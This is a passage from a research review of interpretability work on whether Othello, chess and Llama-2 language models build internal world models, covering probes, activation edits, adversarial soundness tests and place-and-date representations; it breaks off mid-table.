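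"Shortcut" is a misleading word for these detectors. The 1,036 arrangements are the complete rule for legal moves on an eight-by-eight board, written out square by square. Given a correct board, a network that detected all of them perfectly would never produce an illegal move. The detectors are local, since one for A1 doesn't help at H8, but they are exact, whereas the A4 rule is both local and approximate.

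The network also seems to use some approximate cues at this stage. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. Nobody can play in a corner in the first few moves, and corner moves become more likely later, so the move number alone helps predict them.

### Finding the rules automatically

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, replaced the manual search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the number is how strongly a neuron fires, and the questions can cover the state of each square, the last move, and which discs that move flipped. Each prediction uses at most four questions. The researchers fitted one tree to every neuron, using 6,000 games.

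Each path through a tree that ends in strong firing gives a rule. For example, "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move (columns are numbered from zero). A neuron's full description is a list of these rules, and any one of them is enough to make it fire.

In the sixth layer, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. They did better than weighted sums of a few board features, which can't express conditions that matter only in combination. The neurons they fit best are mostly in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network turns the board into legal moves. The trees fit less well in the earlier layers, where the network computes the flips, so they provide the least evidence about the step in dispute.

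Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, whole layers at a time. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply.

In a finer test, the researchers checked whether the neurons for one rule matter only for that rule. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They disabled the neurons whose trees matched the target line. Then they compared positions where only the target line made the move legal with positions where only the control line did.

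| Effect on the move's probability | Target, all squares | Control, all squares | Target, outer 48 | Control, outer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The effect is specific to the rule but far from complete. After the researchers disabled every neuron they had matched to the rule, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases, even on the outer squares. They conclude that the network also predicts the move in ways their method misses.

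One of the missing mechanisms may be less local. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes attention heads in the first four layers that update the current reading of a disc's colour using earlier moves that flipped it. Each head does this for a whole region of the board. Maar also identified neurons that fire when a particular disc should flip, but when he disabled all the others, the network no longer flipped discs correctly. Either the list of flipping neurons was incomplete or they depend on the rest of the network. Either way, a list of separate rules doesn't yet explain how the network computes the board.

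### Must a world model be compact?

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, argues that a collection of rules like this falls short of the kind of world model people have. By Mitchell's definition, a world model is causal, relevant to the task, easy to use, and abstract or compressed rather than a large set of statistical associations. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' result and failed. Mitchell therefore accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal, but has doubts about its abstraction and ease of use.

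Mitchell compares Othello-GPT to two models of the planets. Ptolemy's system predicted their positions by adding circles to circles, whereas an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, makes it easy to work out where the planets will be. If Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's system and couldn't easily be adapted to a ten-by-ten board. Mitchell expects such collections of shortcuts to break down in sufficiently new situations.

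Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, separate two achievements that Mitchell's definition combines. One is tracking a changing situation, which Othello-GPT does by updating a board and acting on it. The other is grasping the principle behind the facts, which they say requires a compact circuit. Their example is a small network trained on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around as on a clock. It first memorized its training examples and later learned to represent numbers as angles and add the angles.

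Beckmann and Queloz think Othello-GPT can track the state of its world even if it relies on heuristics. People rely on heuristics too. But how the model computes its moves still matters to them, because they think many separate shortcuts deserve less trust than a unified mechanism, and you can't tell from good performance which of the two produced it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires a simple probe and a simple description of the world, but the network can compute the board from the moves in an arbitrarily complicated way. Othello-GPT is also one of their examples of a network that combines a world model with brittle heuristics.

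Even if the route to the board can be as complicated as we like, they can consistently refuse to credit a table of every possible tic-tac-toe game with a model of the game, because the table keeps a separate row for every order of play. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the early rules all contribute to the same 64 readings, and the later detectors work from those. Nanda took a similar view in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that many circuits compute one world model and many others use it.

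Singh and colleagues tested whether the network stores a second copy of the board. They took its activations after the sixth layer, removed the directions that a linear probe used to read each square, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they equate with guessing among the three possible states of a square. Always answering "empty" would usually do better than that, so the new probe may have been poorly fitted. If the result holds, the network has only one linearly decodable board at that layer. That representation is compact, even if the network uses many local shortcuts to compute it.

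There is also some evidence that the representation is abstract. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a copy of the game with scrambled tokens, so the same token stood for different squares in the two games. After a rotation, the probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions, so the arrangement of the board is not tied to particular tokens. But the network had trained on 20 million games of each kind, and the result is about how it stores the board, not how it works out the flips.

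### What would shortcuts get wrong?

If the model correctly applies the rules to each move, it will get every board right, even unusual ones, but if it relies on shortcuts that are usually right, it should fail on boards where many of them don't hold.

When Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the network to encode impossible boards, it still predicted the legal moves almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence for a general rule than it seems, because a detector that responds to one line of discs will also be right on an impossible board, as long as the line itself is familiar. The edits also supplied the board directly, so they tested only the step from the board to the moves.

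Cases where a usually reliable pattern breaks are more informative. Othello players nearly always alternate, except when one has to pass, and the move list doesn't mark passes. Garg found that the network's top-ranked move was legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass. The error rate is about 22 times higher after a pass, as we would expect if the network used local shortcuts.

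But there are other explanations. Passes tend to come late in the game, when the network is less accurate anyway, and the network must also infer that a player had no legal move. A network that assumed that players always alternate would predict moves for the wrong player after a pass and do far worse than 98.67%, so this network handles most passes correctly.

Cao and colleagues found that accuracy also falls as games get longer. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on both Othello and a variant in which fewer of the trapped discs flip. As play went on, probes for the variant's board became steadily less accurate on the squares where the two games differed. These declines are evidence against an exact replay, but they don't distinguish shortcuts from a general but imperfect procedure. Later boards depend on more flips, so either method would have more chances to go wrong.

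Mitchell's ten-by-ten board can't show whether Othello-GPT applies the rules or uses local shortcuts, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail however it computed the flips. A more direct test would be to predict individual errors. If rules like the one for A4 cause the illegal moves, the network should make more illegal moves in positions where several such rules fail at once. Lin and colleagues proposed checking whether the network's errors occur in rare cases that its rules handle badly.

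### Could eight layers do anything else?

Replaying a game takes up to 60 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Othello-GPT has eight layers. If it finishes the board for move 20 in the sixth layer, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board at move 21, but the network should already have finished the board for move 21 by the sixth layer. If the network had to finish each board before computing the next, each move would need at least one more layer, and the network would soon run out of layers.

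A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post concluded that the network must work out each board from only partly processed information about earlier moves. One way to do this is to make good guesses that later layers correct.

The architecture also requires some repetition, because different squares correspond to different directions in the same vector. Even a general test for trapped discs would need separate connections for each square, so a neuron that handles only a few squares is weak evidence against a general rule.

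Another commenter compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers by computing all the digits at once. Someone who examined the circuit's parts one by one would see only simple, apparently unrelated checks. In the theory of such circuits, a family of circuits counts as an algorithm if a short program can generate the circuit for every input size. By this standard, the number of rules in the network matters less than whether a short program can generate them all.

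The Othello model applies the rules in its legal-move detectors, since one sentence defines all 1,036 arrangements. Whether it also applies the flipping rules is unknown. Beckmann and Queloz's addition network shows that a finite network can learn a compact procedure, but addition modulo 113 takes the same number of steps for any pair of numbers, while an Othello game needs another step with every move.

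Othello's symmetry suggests a way to find out. Rotating the board by half a turn takes A4 to H5 and leaves the starting position unchanged. If the A4 rule belongs to a compact scheme, the network should have a matching rule for H5, G5, F5 and E5, and its other rules should have matches too. If it does, the network has something like a general, though imperfect, procedure for flipping discs. If its rules differ arbitrarily from one side of the board to the other, Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy fits.

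## Do chess models use the board that probes find in them?

The best evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board comes from a network trained on random games. Human games are closer to ordinary text, because people choose their moves for reasons that the record leaves out, and billions of recorded chess games are available for training. Chess also has more complicated rules than Othello. Its six types of piece move differently, and players may not leave their own king under attack. But the chess board is simpler to track in one way, because a piece keeps its colour for the whole game and nearly always its type, so a model mostly has to track where each piece has gone.

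### Asking a model where its pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 chess games. Their notation gives only the start and destination of each move, so f1b5 means whatever piece is on f1 moves to b5. Each square is one token, so researchers can test the model without a probe. If the input is a game followed by f1, the model's next token is its prediction of where the piece on f1 will go. Suppose that piece is a bishop. If the model predicts g1, it has probably lost track of the piece's type, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2 when a piece of the same colour is already there, it has probably lost track of the piece on g2.

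The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games that the model hadn't seen. For the piece that the player actually moved, the model's top answer was a legal destination 97.7% of the time. For other movable pieces, the rate was 91.9%. The researchers expected this drop, because those pieces often had no sensible legal moves, and the training games contain few senseless moves. With only 15,000 training games, the two rates were 74.0% and 65.5%.

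In another version, the researchers added the piece's letter to some of the training moves. They could then enter N after a game's moves to ask where a knight was. After training on the full 200,000 games, the model output a square with a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6% of the time.

These results describe behaviour and don't show whether the network represents a board internally. Later benchmarks require networks to output the board itself. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses 10 million games to compare how well different network designs learn to derive the exact position from the moves.

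### Reading the board and the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess and examined their internals. Each token was a single character, and the games were in standard notation, where "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. The notation usually omits the starting square, so the model has to infer which knight could have made the move. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. The larger model scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which has an Elo rating of roughly 1300. Karvonen checked 100 of the model's games against the training set, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game there.

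Karvonen's linear probes classified each square into one of 13 classes: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either the player to move or the opponent. The best probes were right on 99.6% of squares for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. An accuracy of 75% is easier to reach than it sounds, because at least half of a chessboard is always empty. The gap is clearer for individual piece types, where F1 scores were at least 0.97 for every type in the trained networks and between 0.47 and 0.69 in the untrained ones.

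Accuracy per square can make a probe look better than it is, as a reader pointed out in *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, a comment on an early account of this work. A probe with 99.6% accuracy per square misreads an average of 0.26 of the 64 squares on a board, so it reads at least 74% of boards without error. At 99.1%, the minimum is 42%.

Karvonen's baselines also include nothing like Garg's no-flip board for Othello. The move "Nf3" already names a piece and the square it lands on, so a classifier that only recorded the last piece to arrive on each square might do much better than 75%.

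The network also represents the players' skill, which isn't on the board. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using the activations between turns 25 and 35. It was 90.5% accurate on the larger model, against 69.3% on an untrained network. If a world model represents the state of whatever produced the data, the players' skill belongs in it, because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

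### Deleting a piece

To test whether the network uses the board that the probe finds, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn" direction for c2 from the residual stream. The list of moves given to the network stayed the same. If the network uses the probe's board, it should play as though c2 were empty. Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the original board and on the board without the piece.

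| Model | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edit | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited model scores only 40.5% mainly because it moves the deleted piece, so the edit could have raised the score to 92.0% just by discouraging that move.

The results for the real board are more informative. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited board, such as a queen moving to c2 when its own pawn was still there on the real board. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of the model's moves could have been legal only on the edited board. If the edit had just discouraged the model from moving the pawn, the model wouldn't have treated the pawn's square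 as empty, so this is good evidence that the network uses the board that probes find.

The edit is cruder than the ones in Othello. It left 8% of moves illegal and made the probe's reading of other pawns less distinct. In the best case, where Karvonen tried many edit strengths in each position and kept one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal.

Karvonen also edited the model's representation of player skill. The most effective edit used a vector, the difference between the model's average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. In normal games, adding this vector to the larger model's activations raised its score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

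The model probably plays poorly after random openings because it predicts the moves the players would make rather than the moves that would win. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as games between weak players. The poor play is therefore not good evidence that the model has lost track of the board. Illegal moves would be better evidence, since even weak players rarely make them.

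### Soundness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for illegal moves deliberately. They asked whether chess models are sound, meaning that they never answer a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations after a sequence s, and m(s) the continuation that the model picks. The model is sound if

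m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s that has a continuation. A sound model doesn't have to know every legal move. If it had only one legal reply ready for each position, it would still be sound. But a single illegal reply, in any game that the rules permit, proves that it isn't. The legal-move rate is a much weaker standard because it is an average over ordinary games.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games, up to 10 million. The other three contained games by people or chess engines, and the largest had 16 million human games from Lichess. One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal tokens. The other two added a board probe to each of these and trained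 it together with the network, so that training also made the board easier to read from the network.

Each model then played black against an adversary that makes only legal moves. The strongest adversary considers every legal move a, looks at the probabilities that the model would give to illegal replies b, and plays the move that makes the likeliest illegal reply as probable as possible:

a* = argmax over a ∈ W(s) of [ max over b ∉ W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

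Here M(b | sa) is the model's probability for b after the sequence s followed by a. A second adversary instead attacks the board probe, by playing the legal move after which the probe reads the board least accurately. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also had white play random legal moves or the legal move the model rated most probable. They included forced detours, in which white plays the legal move the model rates least probable, but these did about as well as random moves.

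They ran each attack from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training games. An attack succeeded if the model made an illegal move or predicted the end of a game that wasn't over. The table gives the results for two models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Both made legal moves about 99.9% of the time on new games of the kind they had trained on.

| White's moves | 10 million random games: attacks that succeeded (%) | 16 million Lichess games (%) | Lichess model, after 60 random moves (%) |
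|---|---|---|---|
| chosen to draw an illegal reply | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |
| chosen to mislead the board probe | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| the model's own favourite | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |

None of the 24 models was sound, even though the legal-move rates of those trained on the three largest sets ranged from 99.75% to 99.98%. Some of the contrast arises because the legal-move rate is per move and the attack rates are per game. A model that makes legal moves 99.85% of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 10% of games in which it made 70 moves, which is far too few to explain an attack rate of 97.2%.

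The Lichess model seems to do much better, except when games open with random moves. The strongest attack then succeeds 66.7% of the time after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play tends to steer games back to familiar positions, which hides gaps in what it has learned. They conclude that the Lichess model hasn't learned the abstract rules. But random openings also test whether a model can keep track of an unfamiliar game, and a network could have learned the rules and still fail at that. By contrast, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer with 270 million parameters consistently chose valid moves in situations very different from its training data.

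### What the illegal moves have to do with the board

An unsound model may still use its board. It could represent every piece correctly and then move one that has to stay put to protect the king. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types and found only two that clearly point to a wrong board: moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors included picking a piece that couldn't move and breaking more complicated rules, such as those for castling. These errors could come from a wrong board or from poor knowledge of the rules. The strongest attack produced more of these ambiguous errors than the other attacks did.

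Some failures have little to do with chess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable past that length, especially those trained to spread their probability over all legal moves. This helps explain why even random play by white defeated those models in more than 80% of games. Balogh and Jelasity take the unreliability as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board, since a board doesn't depend on the length of the game. But these networks have a separate learned vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond the longest game. Any computation that receives those vectors may fail, including one that uses a board. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, and some of these could make legal moves after move 150. But the LLaMA networks were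 even easier to attack overall and made most of their errors before that point, so the length limit doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

An attack also counts as successful if the model predicts the end of a game that isn't over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. No game in that training set ended by resignation, so the false endings were real mistakes. But about 70% of the Lichess model's training games stopped early, usually when someone resigned, so when that model predicts an ending after a blunder, it may be correctly predicting a resignation.

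### Three arguments that the models ignore the board

Balogh and Jelasity go further and argue that in most of their models, the board that the probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next move.

One argument that chess models don't use the probed board is that attacking the probe is a poor way to make a model break the rules. The attack made the probe less accurate, but it made both models in the table break the rules less often than playing random moves against them did. If the models chose their moves from the probed board, positions that mislead the probe should also mislead them.

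The success rates don't account for how long the games lasted. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, games under the probe attack lasted an average of 43.9 moves after the opening, compared with 106.5 when white moved at random. The probe attack therefore caused about 1.2 failures per 100 moves and random play about 0.6. The failure rate per move was higher under the probe attack for all 12 models trained on random games, though for some the difference was only a few percent. This removes much of the evidence that the network and the probed board are unrelated. It doesn't show that the network uses the probed board, since some positions may be hard for the probe and the network for separate reasons.

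Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the models' illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. Under the probe attack, this was true of 19.3% of illegal moves for the Lichess model and 14.4% for the model trained on 10 million random games. They take these low figures as a sign that the probe's mistakes don't explain the model's. But if the probe's and model's mistakes were unrelated, the figures should be even lower, because misreading a few squares makes only a few extra moves legal. To interpret 19.3%, we would need to know how often the same illegal moves become legal when the probe's mistakes are swapped with those from another position. In some models trained on less data, more than half of the illegal moves were legal on the probed board.

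The argument from joint training is stronger. Training the Lichess network together with a probe raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the legal-move rate stayed at about 99.8%. The strongest attack's success rate fell only from about 39% to 35%, and from 86.4% to 79.7% after 60 random moves. For the model trained on 10 million random games, it did not fall. If a wrong board were causing most of the illegal moves, we would expect a better board to prevent more of them.

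Whether the network can use the better board depends on which layer holds it. Balogh and Jelasity's probes were applied to the output of the last layer, which the network uses only to compute a score for each token. Later positions can't use that output, because their attention draws on the outputs of earlier layers. Each score is a weighted sum, which can't determine from the pieces alone whether, say, a rook's path is clear. The network could therefore satisfy the extra objective by encoding an accurate board in the last layer's output, too late for any layer to use it. The one-layer Othello network had the same limitation. Joint training could still have improved the board in earlier layers, as its designers hoped, but probe accuracy at the last layer can't show whether it did.

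The remaining argument compares gradients, which show how to change the activations to reduce an error. Balogh and Jelasity computed the gradients of the next-token error and the probe's error at the last layer. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was never above 0.034, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. They conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the representation.

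But a small cosine doesn't show that the network keeps the two tasks separate, because in a space with 768 dimensions almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so a single unrelated pair could easily have a cosine of 0.034. As an average over 10,000 games, 0.034 may even reflect a slight real alignment, since the average for unrelated pairs should be closer to zero.

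These gradients also measure something other than use. Because both the probe and the scoring step are linear, the gradients have a simple form:

g_token = Uᵀ(p − y)

g_board = Vᵀ(q − b)

U and V are the weights of the scoring step and the probe, p and q are their predicted probabilities, and y and b are the correct answers. Each gradient depends on the remaining errors. In human games, much of the next-token error comes from not knowing which legal move the player will choose, while the board error comes from the few squares that the probe gets wrong. There is therefore no reason to expect the two gradients to point the same way, even in a network that used a board in its middle layers to find the legal moves.

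Directions don't have to be similar to have similar effects, either. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two variants of Othello. The probe directions for the two games were only moderately similar, yet editing the board with one game's directions worked nearly as well in the other.

### Do the two results conflict?

Karvonen's best edits covered the last four layers of the eight-layer network, and every other layer from the sixth to the fourteenth in the 16-layer one. (Karvonen appears to number layers from zero.) Editing a single layer of the smaller network gave these results:

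| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board (%) |
|---|---|
| first | 7.7 |
| second | 23.0 |
| third | 47.6 |
| fourth | 73.4 |
| fifth | 85.5 |
| sixth | 77.2 |
| seventh | 56.8 |
| eighth | 42.5 |

Without an edit, the rate was 41.0%. Editing the fifth layer more than doubled it, while editing the last layer barely changed it. So in Karvonen's network too, the board in the middle layers affects the next move much more than the board in the last layer does.

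The two results are therefore compatible. Balogh and Jelasity show that their models are unsound, and probably that the board in the last layer doesn't determine the moves. They don't show that the board in earlier layers has no effect on the moves. Karvonen's edits are direct evidence that two networks use the board they store, but those networks were trained differently and take a different notation as input, so the finding may not carry over to Balogh and Jelasity's models. The probes also differ in how they label pieces. Karvonen's label them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, while Balogh and Jelasity's label them as white or black. A network could store the board in both forms and use only one of them.

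Researchers could settle whether Balogh and Jelasity's models use their boards by repeating Karvonen's edits on them. Erasiel has publicly posted all 48 models, along with 24 board probes, in *chess-models*. Researchers would train new probes on every layer, with both kinds of label, then delete pieces at each layer and count how many of the model's moves are legal only on the edited board. As a control, they would add random vectors of the same length as the edits. If edits to the middle layers produced many such moves and the random vectors didn't, these models would be using their boards too.

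The same method could explain the illegal moves. Researchers could take the positions where an adversary got the model to make an illegal move, find those where the middle-layer probe's output differs from the actual board, and edit the activations until the two match. If the model then usually made a legal move, the wrong board was the cause. If it still made the illegal move, or if the probe's output was correct before any edit, the fault would more likely be in how the network uses the board to choose a move.

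## What was found when probes looked for places and dates in language models?

Othello and chess models learn from lists of moves, from which a short program can compute the board that the model ought to represent. No program can compute the state of the world from the wide-ranging text that a language model learns from, but some facts about the world have exact labels, such as a city's latitude and longitude or the year a composer died. Gurnee and Tegmark used such labels to look for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

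### Six lists of names

The researchers compiled three lists of places and three of things with dates. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the headlines were from the *New York Times* of 2010 to 2020. Each place on the world list needed a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views in three years. The researchers put the creator's name before the title of each song, film or book, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". They never split one creator's works between the training and test sets, so a probe couldn't score well just by recognizing the artist.

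They fitted a ridge regression at every layer. The table gives R² on the test names, 60% of the way through the layers.

| List | Names | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
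| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models did better on every list. Within a model, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Results were weakest for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because few people write about its individual schools and bridges. The largest model's R² of 0.359 leaves a typical error of about four-fifths of the standard deviation, so even that model has only a rough map of the city.

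The nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 neurons, never beat the linear one by more than 0.02 and did worse on several lists. A weighted sum of the activations is therefore enough to read a location or a date. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also recovered both kinds of information from models newer than Llama-2, using only the vectors they output.

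### Did the model arrange the map, or did the probe?

A probe could build such a map using only yes-or-no features for countries. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out each country in turn, training the probe on places in the other countries and testing it on the one left out. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. In a separate test, they left out a whole type of entity, such as lakes or books.

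They scored these tests by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all the names that the probe puts closer to the place's true location than it puts the place itself. Zero is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the 70B model:

| List | Block left out | Error, block in training | Error, block left out | Error, type in training | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
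| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the probe's error on that country more than doubles, but it still tends to put the country in the right direction from the centre of the data, though at the wrong spot. If the model had only country features, the probe should fail on the missing country, because it would have no way to learn what weight to give that country's feature. Gurnee and Tegmark call this result weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe has to convert into latitude and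 longitude. They concede that broader features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for western Europe would let the probe place France roughly right even if its training data included no French towns.

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data hardly changed the results, but this is an easier test than leaving out a country. Most centuries have neighbours on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate between them.

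Leaving an entity type out of the probe's training data tests whether the model represents latitude differently for, say, cities and lakes. The probe mostly worked on the types left out, which counts against separate representations. The exception was songs, films and books. Their predicted dates were still largely in the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the errors arose because the entity types aren't spread evenly over time.

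To leave less room for memorization, they also trained probes on only the principal components of the activations, the directions in which the activations vary most. These probes had a hundred to a thousand times fewer weights. A few components were enough to put the names in roughly the right order, but a high R² required many more. Location must therefore account for a good deal of the variation in the activations. That would also be true if the names clustered by country, so this test is weaker evidence against country features than against memorization.

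Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name made almost no difference to the probe's R², so the model produces the information without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² by more than the researchers expected, and writing the name in capitals also lowered it. None of these tests measures how much of the map could be recovered from ordinary word statistics.

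### A curved map

Ridge regression fixes its target in advance, as a year or a latitude. The model may encode something else more clearly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, went back to the same lists with a method called the Manifold Probe, which fits the target as well as the weights. For dates, it looks for a function f of the year z, weights w and a constant b that minimize

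Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂J(f)

where xᵢ is the activation vector for name i and J(f) is a penalty on functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect and useless answer. The probe then finds the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A regression in the opposite direction gives the vector uₖ along which the activations change with each function, and the sum

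φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

traces a curve through activation space as the year runs from 1950 to 2020. For places, z is a pair of coordinates and φ is a curved sheet.

Modell fitted the probe to 29,503 works and 17,381 US places in the 7B model. For dates, the most readable function was almost the year itself, so the year had been the right target for ridge regression. For places, the most readable function was more readable than either latitude or longitude. When Modell rotated the functions so that each was near zero over most of its range, the functions for time picked out decades, and many of the functions for space picked out single US states.

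That fits a guess by Gurnee and Tegmark, who expected the model to represent places with a mesh that has several levels of detail, in which each place is a blend of nearby reference points. But it doesn't rule out membership features. If a linear probe can read "in Texas" directly, the model may have a feature for Texas, or it may have a smooth sheet that bends through enough dimensions for a weighted sum to isolate Texas. The smoothness of the fitted sheet doesn't show which is true, because the penalty J favours smooth functions.

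### Neurons that follow place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark's claims are more careful than their title, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They write that Llama-2 has the "basic ingredients of a world model", but that a map alone isn't a dynamic causal world model. They also say that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it. They "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations belong to a fuller model used for prediction.

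To look for signs that the model uses what the probes found, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some that track location or date across all the types of entity, and they call this "very strong evidence" that the model has learned these features and makes use of them. The correlation is less surprising than it sounds, since any neuron chosen for its resemblance to a good probe will be a fairly good probe. But the search also shows that training, with no coordinates to learn from, produced neurons that read or write in that direction.

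The experiments in their appendix are more direct. They gave the 7B model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", held one time neuron at a series of fixed values, and measured the probabilities of the next digit. In all three cases, changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted. For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from the layer. Three prompts is a small sample, but the predicted decade is the right output to measure for this claim.

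They also set single neurons to zero and, for each one, listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the next word in several of these passages was "Europe". For another, in most passages it was a climate code. One passage describes a town's "tropical savanna climate" and then gives the code for that climate, Aw, so the model could have predicted the code without knowing where the town is. For the two time neurons, the predictions that worsened most were mainly of album and song titles rather than dates. These lists include only the worst cases, so they can't show how much a neuron matters on average.

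### Moving a city

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) looked for the missing causal evidence for places. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Their probes predicted the coordinates of cities in 100 countries, and this time nonlinear probes did better than linear ones.

The researchers edited the activations step by step, much as Li and colleagues had done for Othello boards. In one experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Edits that brought the probe's reading closer to the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, edits in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. When they edited Tokyo's activations to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan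 and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Because the classifier was not part of GPT-Neo, these results show that the edits reach the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo uses them.

The other experiment used the next word GPT-Neo itself predicted. The prompt named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". The researchers edited the layer 12 vector at the last token of the city's name for 80 steps, then let the model continue.

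| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in top-five accuracy (points) | Mean change in the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards the true location | +0.18 | +0.35 | +0.0118 |
| away from it | −49.59 | −69.84 | −9.25 |

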